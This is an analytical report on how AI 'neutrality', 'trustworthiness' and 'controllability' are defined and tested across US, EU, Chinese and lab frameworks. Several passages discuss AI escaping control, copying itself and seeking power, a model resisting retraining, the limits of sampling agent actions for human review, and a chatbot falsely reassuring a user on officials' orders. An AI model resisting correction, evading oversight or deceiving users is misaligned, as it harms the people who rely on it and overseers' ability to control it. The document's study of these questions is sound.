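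The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model must not manipulate its responses to favour an ideological dogma. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so the neutrality principle is partly a rule about disclosure.

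The executive order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, but Vought leaves the example out. To meet the principles as written, a model would also have to avoid conservative dogmas. But because the order names only one side's dogma, vendors can infer which bias the government most wants them to remove.

Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
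- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises training, risks and benchmark scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report replies that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask what the vendor did to make the model factual, what standing instructions it gave the model and what its filters block. It can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with a foreign government's regulations. The last answer would reveal both changes made to pass China's standard and changes made to comply with the EU's rules.

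The memorandum has no question bank, reference answers or numerical pass mark. Two agencies could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and a vendor can choose a bias test on which its model does well. If a model breaks the principles and the vendor refuses to correct it, the agency can end the contract. The rules exclude national security systems and lapse after two years unless the budget office extends them.

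The American rules apply only to models the government buys, so a company that disagrees with the US government's idea of neutrality can still sell its model to everyone else. China's standard covers any model the public can use.

### What the EU requires

The AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, marking exams, scoring credit and controlling borders, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, cybersecurity and robustness (how well a system copes with errors and unexpected inputs). Companies must also check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination or damage fundamental rights, though the Act sets no test of political opinions. They must choose their metrics and thresholds before testing, which makes it harder to pick a pass mark that suits the results.

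In most cases the company assesses its own system, and the word "appropriate" in the EU AI Act gives it wide discretion. If hiring software wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified men and 15 per cent of qualified women, the Act gives no figure for judging whether that gap is acceptable. European standards bodies are working out the technical details, so committees of specialists may make value judgements that the legislators avoided.

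The EU AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the standards were late. Under the proposal, they would start by December 2027 for uses such as hiring and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

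### How CAISI scores agreement with the CCP

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Most of its 19 benchmarks tested skills and security, but it also asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. The testers checked the replies for particular CCP narratives. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American models did.

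A rate can be four times as high as another and still be low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It gave each model a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of CCP talking points that the model agrees with when it answers a question. If question *j* has *n*ⱼ talking points on the testers' list and the reply agrees with *r*ⱼ of them, then over *m* questions

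score = (1/*m*) Σ *r*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ.

Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was close to that of DeepSeek R1-0528.

CAISI warns that Kimi's score of 26 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1's 12 per cent aren't directly comparable, because it had expanded both the questions and the list of narratives. The scores therefore don't show that Kimi repeats twice as much propaganda. For example, a reply that agrees with one of four listed talking points would score 25 per cent, but the same reply would score 12.5 per cent if the testers added four more points that it didn't mention.

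CAISI calls a model with a high score "censored", but by the definition above, the score measures only agreement with talking points. A model that refused every question would therefore score zero. Reporting the refusal rate separately would show when a model withholds answers.

### Whether CAISI's mandate biases its results

CAISI's purpose is openly national. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The organisation is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and NIST lists among its tasks looking for malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

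A motive doesn't make a measurement wrong, and CAISI has published results that favour Chinese companies. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available attacks hijacked that Chinese model when it was working as an agent. National priorities show in which questions CAISI chooses. Its narrative test checks for the CCP's talking points, so an American model that repeated its own government's misleading claims would not be penalised.

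CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 cover capabilities, along with cost for DeepSeek and safeguards for GLM-5.2, but give no CCP alignment score. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute (CAISI, 2026) covers cyber capabilities. The newer reports still show how much the choice of benchmarks matters. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it only matched, roughly, one released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is a good reason to trust them more than a developer's own selection.

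### Refusals, false statements and official accounts

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a broader test, in which the company Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models and scored their "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1. A reply leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, takes the side of government authority or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Readers at least know what the score means, because the test states its perspective.

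Readers can also choose whether to count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or exclude it. Suppose a model gives 20 pro-China replies and 40 critical ones, and refuses 40 times. If refusals count as 0, it scores −0.2, which is mildly critical of China. Excluding them lowers the score to −0.33, while counting them as +1 raises it to +0.2, which is mildly pro-China.

Ozerov found that Chinese models sometimes criticise China sharply, and that some models from other countries occasionally repeat CCP narratives. Most models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. China's standard rewards this behaviour, although the test can't show that the standard caused it. Forcing the models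 to answer yes or no changed the results, sometimes substantially, and more models then reasoned about what answer the testers expected.

A test that counts only refusals would miss replies that give the official framing. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), reviewers read 128 Chinese-language replies from four models to the same 32 politically sensitive prompts. Alibaba's Qwen model gave the official framing in 94 per cent of its replies. DeepSeek did so in 78 per cent and made factual errors in 34 per cent. Another Chinese model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 questions accurately in English, but in Chinese it refused those about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. It evidently had the facts, so training it on more history wouldn't stop the refusals.

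The choice of topics also determines what a test can find. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an experiment by CEIAS, a think tank on Asia, used questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to CCP messages in about one in three answers on these sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. Testers who asked only about China would not have seen this. Another think tank, CEPA, reported an audit of DeepSeek's answers to seven questions about the war in Ukraine. The English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several Russian ones endorsed the Kremlin's claims or added misleading details. Seven questions are too few to show reliably how often this happens.

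Other testers look for balance. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17 to 41 per cent of the answers balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). That result depends on what the company considers balanced. On a question of fact, such as whether soldiers shot protesters in Beijing in 1989, an accurate answer doesn't give both sides equal weight.

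### What OpenAI and Anthropic count as even-handed

American developers have built their own tests of political bias, mostly around disputes in American politics. OpenAI published one in October 2025, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI judge checks the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers all replies, including those about recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles political questions.

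Anthropic published a different test a month later. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides, such as an essay in favour of each party's health policy. An AI judge checks whether the model helps both sides equally well, whether it acknowledges opposing arguments and whether it refuses. The scores for equal help were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 per cent for Grok 4, 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 89 per cent for GPT-5 and 66 per cent for Llama 4. The judge was a Claude model, although Anthropic also tried other judges.

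Anthropic and OpenAI define a good reply differently. A model that writes a passionate speech for whichever side asks could score well for equal help on Anthropic's test, but it would lose points on OpenAI's if the speech inflamed the user's views. A model that gives everyone the same dry summary would be safer on OpenAI's test.

Paired prompts have the advantage of not requiring anyone to locate the political centre, and Vought mentions them as an example of how vendors might test for bias. But someone has to decide which disputes have two sides that deserve equal help. A model that argued equally well that vaccines cause autism and that they don't would be even-handed, but it would break the American government's truth-seeking principle. If the testers leave that pair out because the evidence is clear, they have judged where legitimate disagreement ends. That judgement is easy for vaccines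 but much harder for whether a minimum wage reduces employment.

### Whether neutrality can be measured without a baseline

A test that places models on a scale from left to right needs a zero point. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three AI judges to score eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over forming a union. The scale runs from −100 (completely right-wing) to +100 (completely left-wing). To check the judges, the researchers also gave them three replies, written to be left-wing, right-wing and balanced, which scored 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5 on average. The judges closely agreed about the balanced reply, but they placed it left of zero.

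This may reflect the judges' bias, the wording of the researchers' reply, or the scale itself. The judges rate ten traits, half of which count as liberal and half as conservative. The traits include "moral certainty" and "nuanced pragmatism", and a balanced reply will show more nuance than certainty. Its score therefore depends partly on whether the scale's makers counted each of those traits as liberal or conservative.

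The choice of zero point affects how neutral real models appear. Llama scored 38.6 and Grok −7.8, so Grok appears much closer to neutral. If the balanced reply marks the centre instead, Llama is 23.1 points to the left of it and Grok 23.3 points to the right. The gap between them is 46 points either way. A test like this can therefore rank models from left to right if people accept its traits and weights, but it can't show that any model is neutral unless they also agree on the centre.

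Testers can try to avoid choosing a centre by comparing models with one another. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China differed from those of other models. R1's answers differed consistently across all ten categories of question, but a version of R1 hosted by Amazon showed no such difference. On 100 questions about sensitive American topics, neither version stood out. Most of the comparison models came from Western developers, and the paper acknowledges that Eastern ones might have produced different results. Because the comparison group is the baseline, if every model in it left out the same fact about the United States, the audit would not detect the omission.

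### Separating facts from loyalties

Governments can avoid part of this problem by scoring factual accuracy separately. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty. All six Chinese models tested on it failed, and DeepSeek R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English. R1's written reasoning included the claim that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China's territory since ancient times" and a reference to a duty to convey the One China principle.

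Historians can check the claim about ancient times, and it is false, because no Chinese dynasty annexed Taiwan until the 1680s. Which government collects taxes on the island today is also a factual question. Whether other countries ought to recognise Taiwan as a state is a value judgement that historical evidence can't settle. A single pass mark for "sovereignty" would combine all three questions. It could also make the benchmark conflict directly with China's standard, since an answer that supports Taiwan's independence could undermine national unity as the standard defines it.

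CAISI's phrase "inaccurate and misleading" has a similar problem, because a misleading claim may be true but leave out something important. Historians from several countries could label each narrative on CAISI's list as false, true but selective, or a matter of opinion, without knowing how any model had answered. If most of the narratives were false, a high score would be good evidence that a model was inaccurate, whatever CAISI's motives, but if most were opinions, the score would mainly measure political disagreement.

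The Chinese and American rules treat true statements differently. Under China's standard, a true statement can count as a violation because it harms the national image. The American principles have no such category, and they direct vendors to put historical accuracy first. An American official could still misuse them by calling an inconvenient fact ideological, and outsiders would find that hard to prove without published reference answers. But a vendor could defend its model by showing that the statement was true.

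## What safe, trustworthy and controllable mean in different frameworks

In September 2025, Chinese officials released version 2.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which they said would foster an AI ecosystem that is "safe, trustworthy, and controllable", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Few governments would object to those terms, but, like toxicity, they need to be defined before anyone can test for them. Official definitions have a lot in common, but they differ on what people need protection from and who should control AI systems.

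### Trustworthy by whose standards

The most general definitions come from ISO, the international standards organisation. Its AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. It defines a system as controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. These definitions leave open the contested questions of whose expectations count and who should have control. A ministry that expects a chatbot to keep quiet about a strike and a user who expects an honest answer are both stakeholders. The "external agent" could be another AI system, so a model supervised only by software would still count as controllable.

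Other frameworks list more specific expectations. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as being secure and resilient. The EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group for the European Commission in 2019, say that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements based on this. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted five AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024 to address generative AI, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). China's Framework 2.0 mainly lists risks and countermeasures, but has an appendix on trustworthy AI.

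| Attribute | NIST | EU guidelines | OECD principles | China's Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness or reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety and security | Yes, separately | Yes | Yes | Yes, as one idea |
| Transparency or explainability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoiding unfair bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly through tracing and complaints |
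| Human control | As a means to safety | A requirement in itself | Within other principles | First principle for trustworthy AI |
| Environment | Within safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on jobs | No | In passing | In advice to governments | Yes |
| Political content and social order | No | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" in the first five rows means only that a framework covers the subject, not that the frameworks agree on what it requires. For example, two governments can both require fairness but disagree about whether hiring software may reject qualified women more often than qualified men.

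The difference in the row on human control is more fundamental. The American framework treats the ability to shut a system down or intervene in it as one way of keeping it safe, while the EU's guidelines make human oversight a requirement in its own right. If the symptom bot gave safer advice without a nurse who could overrule it, the American reasoning would count against having the nurse. Under the EU's guidelines, removing the nurse would need a justification other than safer advice.

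Governments also change these lists when their politics change. The OECD's 2024 revision added a call to address misinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. A year later, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. NIST could follow that order and still keep fairness among the seven characteristics, since a company can manage harmful bias without mentioning diversity. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor for comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for super intelligence.

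The EU has kept its own terms in more detailed rules. Its *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose models links "human-centric and trustworthy" AI to protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. A model that gave accurate answers but helped someone rig an election would be untrustworthy in this sense, even if it satisfied every customer.

### Anquan

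The framework's official English version translates the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) as "safety". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain that the word can mean either safety or security. In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and "security" usually means protection from attackers. Chinese officials also use *anquan* for content security, which includes keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's replies.

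Chinese officials made a political decision to put control of content under the same heading as accidents and attacks. The Chinese word for safety also means security, which makes that decision easy to miss in translation, but the word alone doesn't explain it. German *Sicherheit* has the same two meanings, yet German regulators don't treat criticism of the government as a safety risk.

Framework 2.0 treats safety broadly, covering nearly thirty risks in three classes, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as flawed algorithms. Application risks come from its use, and derivative risks are the wider effects of mass adoption, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. The framework also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent the system is, what it is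 used for and how widely it is used.

One of the derivative risks rests on a value judgment. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a passage about AI "upending conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education" and so challenging the traditional social order. Social scientists can measure whether AI changes people's views on having children, but calling that change a safety risk assumes that the traditional order deserves protection. A woman who decides against having children might consider the same change a gain in freedom.

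A defender of the broad meaning of safety could argue that words do cause physical harm. A false rumour about a poisoned well can start a riot, and the injuries are the same whether the rumour is classed as a safety problem or a content problem. The methods also overlap, since developers can filter training data to remove either weapons recipes or political dissent. These are good reasons for one team to work on both problems, but they don't justify combining both in one score. China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 has one pass mark for political content and privacy together. Separate scores would let people outside China rely on the part they care about.

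### Loss of control in Framework 2.0

The framework is not binding. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee under China's internet regulator, published it a year after the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which was meant to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers. Sheehan and Singer think the second version is mainly meant for Chinese regulators and developers, partly because officials launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event instead of at the United Nations the following week. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

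Version 1.0 had already mentioned AI that might develop self-awareness and escape human control. In the more detailed passage that Jiang quotes, Version 2.0 says that nobody can rule out a sudden leap in intelligence, after which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, with "risks of vying with humanity for control". A separate passage covers a different danger, loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In that case the model obeys its user, and the failure is that a terrorist can get at its knowledge.

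To address the danger from AI itself, the framework proposes human control at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". It also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs also lists the ability to restore an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did in 2025 to end GPT-4o's sycophantic behaviour.

Chinese experts disagree about how urgent the risk of losing control of AI is. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said on the regulator's website that the framework's core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that ranks loss of control over highly general AI as a medium-to-low priority, on the grounds that it is unlikely to happen soon. Sheehan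 and Singer say concern about political content has so far been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and they expect this to continue. If China introduced a test for loss of control with a pass mark, as it already has for political content, that would be strong evidence for Wang's reading.

### Who can stop, correct and direct a system

"Human control" combines the abilities to stop an AI system, to correct it by changing how it will behave in future (for example, by retraining it), and to direct it by deciding which tasks it does. Someone can have one of these abilities and lack the others. For example, a person might be able to stop a system but not retrain it or choose its tasks.

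Who holds each power depends partly on whether a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights can run and alter a copy.

| Power | Model on the developer's servers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Users can end their own conversation; the developer can shut the model down for everyone | Each operator can stop its own copy; nobody can stop them all |
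| Correct | The developer | Anyone with enough skill and computing power, for their own copy |
| Direct | Users, within the developer's limits | Whoever runs the copy |

A state can acquire any power that the developer has by passing a law or threatening to close the company. The public has power only through the state, the courts or its choices as customers. So saying that a model is "under human control" is incomplete without saying which people control it and what power they have. Sheehan and Singer describe the Communist Party's fear that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". The framework refers to humans in general, so a system that obeyed a foreign company or a Chinese dissident would meet its wording, but the Party would not accept it.

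A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. A factory has leaked solvent into a town's water. Officials fear panic and ask the developer of a popular chatbot to keep the news from users for two days. A resident then asks the chatbot whether the tap water is safe.

| Reply | For the officials | For the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, it is safe | The bot did what they wanted | The answer is false and perhaps dangerous |
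| I can't discuss the water here; please call the water company | The bot kept the news back | The answer is incomplete, but she knows something is missing |
| There has been a leak; don't drink it | The bot disobeyed | The answer is true and useful |

A bot that falsely reassured the resident would get full marks on a controllability test that measured obedience to officials, but none on an honesty test. Under ISO's definition, the same bot is trustworthy to the officials, who can verify that it meets their expectations, and untrustworthy to the resident. Neither tester is mistaken, because they are assessing the bot for different stakeholders. A leaderboard that listed "trustworthiness: 90 per cent" would not show whose trust the score referred to.

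A bot can withhold information without betraying its users. If officials asked the developer to block instructions for making nerve gas, most people would approve, including most who might be curious about the recipe. So it helps to ask whether users would accept a restriction if they knew about it, and whether the bot tells them it exists. The officials could still argue that residents would accept two days of silence to avoid a stampede, but researchers could check that claim by asking people in other towns beforehand.

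### When the three goals conflict

People want a model to obey its operators but also to refuse harmful requests, such as help with poisoning someone. Suppose a test contains 90 harmless instructions and 10 harmful ones, and models are scored on the share they obey. A model that obeys them all scores 100 per cent and one that refuses only the harmful ones scores 90, so the more dangerous model ranks higher.

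The conflict shrinks if controllability is defined more narrowly than obedience. A model can decline a harmful task and still let its operators switch it off or retrain it. Testers could then score a refusal as a failure only when the model also resists being stopped or corrected.

Anyone who can retrain a model can also remove its refusals, so a dictator who controls the developer could soon get help that the model had refused to give. A model that resisted retraining might stop him, but it would also stop engineers trying to fix a fault, and it might mistake one for the other. Preferring a model that always accepts correction means judging that faulty models are a greater danger than bad owners. That seems right at present, because developers often find faults, but it makes the public's safety depend heavily on courts, elections and other restraints on the owners.

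Openness also conflicts with security. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect it for faults and use it without permission. According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models" and that a defect in one model can spread to everything people build on it. Its only countermeasure is better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. The framework's one-click control can't help either, because the developer's switch doesn't control a copy on someone else's laptop. China's government has generally supported open models, so it has accepted some loss of control in return for other benefits.

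Human oversight also takes time. The *Model AI Governance Framework (MGF) for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, calls for meaningful human control of AI agents but says that overseeing all their work continuously "becomes impractical at scale". If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs one minute to check each, checking them all takes 167 hours. One reviewer could check about 5 per cent in a working day. If 10 of the actions were harmful and the reviewer picked at random, the chance of missing all 10 would be about 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent. The company could still truthfully report that a human reviews its agents every day. Sending risky actions to the reviewer first would improve the odds of catching harmful ones, but software would probably have to pick them out.

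### The dispute of November 2026

All the frameworks give people some power over AI, but AI company leaders have argued in public over how much people should keep. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

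Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei said that people will really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That month he also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by rules derived from human values. But he has said that people will often want "to stay in charge", even though AI might decide better. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

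Mills contrasted these views with those of two rivals, neither of whom named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

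Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to autocracy, which he said nobody should accept just because it decides faster. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human agency while building much the same products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its report.

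The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, although Castro reports that he cited essays and interviews arguing for democratic oversight. His distinction between governing and completing tasks answers some of what Mills quoted, and "surrendering free will" is a much stronger phrase than anything she quotes from him. But the distinction does not fit the 2024 essay well, because deciding who gets what, which he offered there only as a possibility, is a large part of governing. His charge against his rivals is partly fair, since they are also automating more and more work, though OpenAI can point to its costly pause in September.

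Everyone in the dispute says people should keep some control, so they disagree mainly about where its benefits outweigh its harms. The argument for handing decisions to machines rests on error rates, and its supporters often cite self-driving cars. Once cars drive more safely than people, requiring a human driver leads to more deaths. The same reasoning applies to the symptom bot. Suppose it is wrong about 1 per cent of 100,000 patients, and a nurse who reviews every reply catches half its mistakes but also overturns 2 per cent of its correct answers. The bot alone would make 1,000 errors. With the nurse's review there would be 2,480, made up of 500 she missed and 1,980 she introduced.

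Someone who values human control only because it prevents mistakes should remove the nurse, but someone who thinks people have a right to a human decision about their care may keep her, even though that means 1,480 more errors. No evaluation can settle that choice, and each side would design a different one. The bot without the nurse would do better on a test that scored only errors, but it would fail a test that required a human to make the final decision, however few errors it made.

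The calculation leaves out rare disasters. A faulty update could make the bot wrong about everybody at once, and then the power to stop it would be worth far more than the power to overrule it on single cases. The health service could keep the power to shut the bot down while letting it make routine decisions, which may be close to what Amodei means by completing tasks under supervision.

An off switch is useful only if people know when to press it and can manage afterwards. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. This could happen without anyone formally handing over power, and while every off switch still worked. A health service could check for this by having its nurses work without the bot one day a month and counting their mistakes. If the count rose every month, the service would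 be losing control of the bot, though no official framework would record any change.

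## Whether a shared value orientation is attainable

A shared value orientation would mean that countries and institutions agree on which values to evaluate AI against. People might agree on this even if they disagree about how much authority to give AI. Optimists think agreement is possible on a broad set of values that includes fairness, honesty and privacy. More cautious people expect agreement only on a minimum set of severe harms to test for, such as helping someone make a pathogen. Sceptics think most of the agreement is only about wording and would disappear if governments had to grade the same AI responses.

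Suppose testers in two countries read the same 100 requests and list the ones a chatbot should refuse. One list has 40 requests, the other has 50, and 30 are on both. The testers agree about 70 of the 100, but that figure includes 40 requests that neither would refuse, which may be recipes and homework. A stricter measure counts only requests that at least one country would refuse. If A and B are the two lists,

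overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 30/60 = 0.5.

Optimists should expect a high overlap for almost every kind of request. People who think only a minimum set of values can be shared should expect a high overlap for requests about pathogens but not for requests about politics. Sceptics should expect a low overlap even for requests about pathogens.

### Agreement for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could accept the same principles of justice. He called this an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons and don't have to accept each other's. For example, a Catholic may support religious freedom because nobody can force faith, while an atheist may support it because the government has no right to interfere with belief.

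Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only because it can't win. His example of such a truce was sixteenth-century Europe, where Catholics and Protestants sometimes tolerated each other but would have imposed their own faith if they had become strong enough. An overlapping consensus is more stable because people would still support its principles if the balance of power changed.

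People can also agree on a test question for different reasons. An American official concerned about national security, a Chinese official concerned about social stability, and a doctor who wants to prevent suffering may all want chatbots to refuse to help make pathogens. All three could write the same test question with the same reference answer. They might disagree, however, when a user asks how an outbreak in her town is spreading. The doctor would want the chatbot to answer, but an official who feared panic might not. A shared test is therefore possible only for requests where the different reasons lead to the same answer.

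Rawls was writing about citizens of a single democracy, who share courts and elections. When he extended his theory to relations between countries in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he expected them to share only a short list of basic rights, such as freedom from slavery. That list is closer to a minimum standard than to a broad set of shared values.

### The GVS-Scale

In January 2026, He and colleagues, who work at a research institute at Nanjing University, published the GVS-Scale, an attempt at a broad set of values. It is the basis for GVS-Bench, the benchmark whose top two models swap places when the weights change. They built the scale from reported incidents rather than a list of principles, using grounded theory, a sociological method in which researchers develop categories from cases.

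Four researchers read the incident reports line by line, labelled the problem in each and discussed their differences until they agreed. This produced 31 concepts. One of them, lethal errors on high-stakes subjects, came from cases such as that of a 60-year-old man who got bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT. The researchers then grouped the concepts into 12 categories and the categories into three layers:

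| Layer | Categories | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline human safety | Physical harm; exploitation of minors and illegal sexual content; violence, hate and extremism; help with cybercrime and exposure of illegal information | Non-negotiable everywhere |
| Universal alignment and integrity | Bias; disinformation and fraud; factual errors; copyright infringement and data leaks; socially inappropriate or low-value replies; false claims about identity | Broadly shared |
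| Contextual and pluralistic values | Cultural, historical and religious sensitivities; political leanings | May vary between cultures |

The researchers had held back a quarter of the incidents, and all of these fitted the existing categories. This shows the categories are wide enough, which is easy to achieve when one of them covers any breach of social norms. It doesn't show that another team would have drawn the same categories or put them in the same layers. Readers also can't tell how many cultures the coders represent, because He and colleagues describe them only as having backgrounds in AI safety and ethics.

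The categories also come less purely from the cases than the method suggests. Before the coding began, the team used a taxonomy of risks to decide which incidents to keep. That taxonomy drew on sources including NIST's framework and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, so the final categories were likely to resemble the ones in those sources. Most of the incidents came from the United States, followed by China, the United Kingdom and Australia, which the researchers attribute partly to differences in media coverage.

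An incident report shows that somebody objected to what an AI system did, but others may not. One of the 1,126 incidents concerns a Chinese educational device that generated an article calling Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant". Many historians would call that fair comment. The researchers classified it as improper treatment of a cultural figure and put it in the layer where values may vary, but they still counted it as a safety incident.

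The non-negotiable layer has a similar problem, because two of its categories contain the word "illegal" and laws differ between countries. A chatbot that explains how to get around a government's internet filter may be helping with a crime in one country but not in another. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, while the US Constitution generally protects it. He and colleagues write that dialogue would allow people to "negotiate non-negotiable human safety boundaries", thereby conceding that nobody has yet settled where those boundaries are.

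The benchmark is also small, with 90 text prompts, or an average of 7.5 per category. If scores within a category varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2 points, the category average would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.2 gives each reply one score against one set of criteria, even in the layer that is supposed to allow for differences between cultures, so a reply about Mao can't receive different scores for readers in Beijing and Taipei. The people who checked GPT-5.2's scores reviewed its judgements instead of scoring the replies independently, which makes agreement more likely.

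These faults don't show that a broad set of values is impossible. Teams in Nigeria, India, Brazil and the United States could each receive the 31 concepts, without the layers, and mark the ones they would never permit. If their choices largely matched, that would be much better evidence than four colleagues agreeing. He and colleagues call the scale a practical framework that doesn't settle disagreements between cultures.

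### What scientists have agreed on

Scientists from China and the West have made some progress towards agreeing on minimum standards. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in 2023, include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, participants agreed on red lines under which developers shouldn't build AI that can autonomously copy or improve itself, seek power or deceive its creators, or AI that enables people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.

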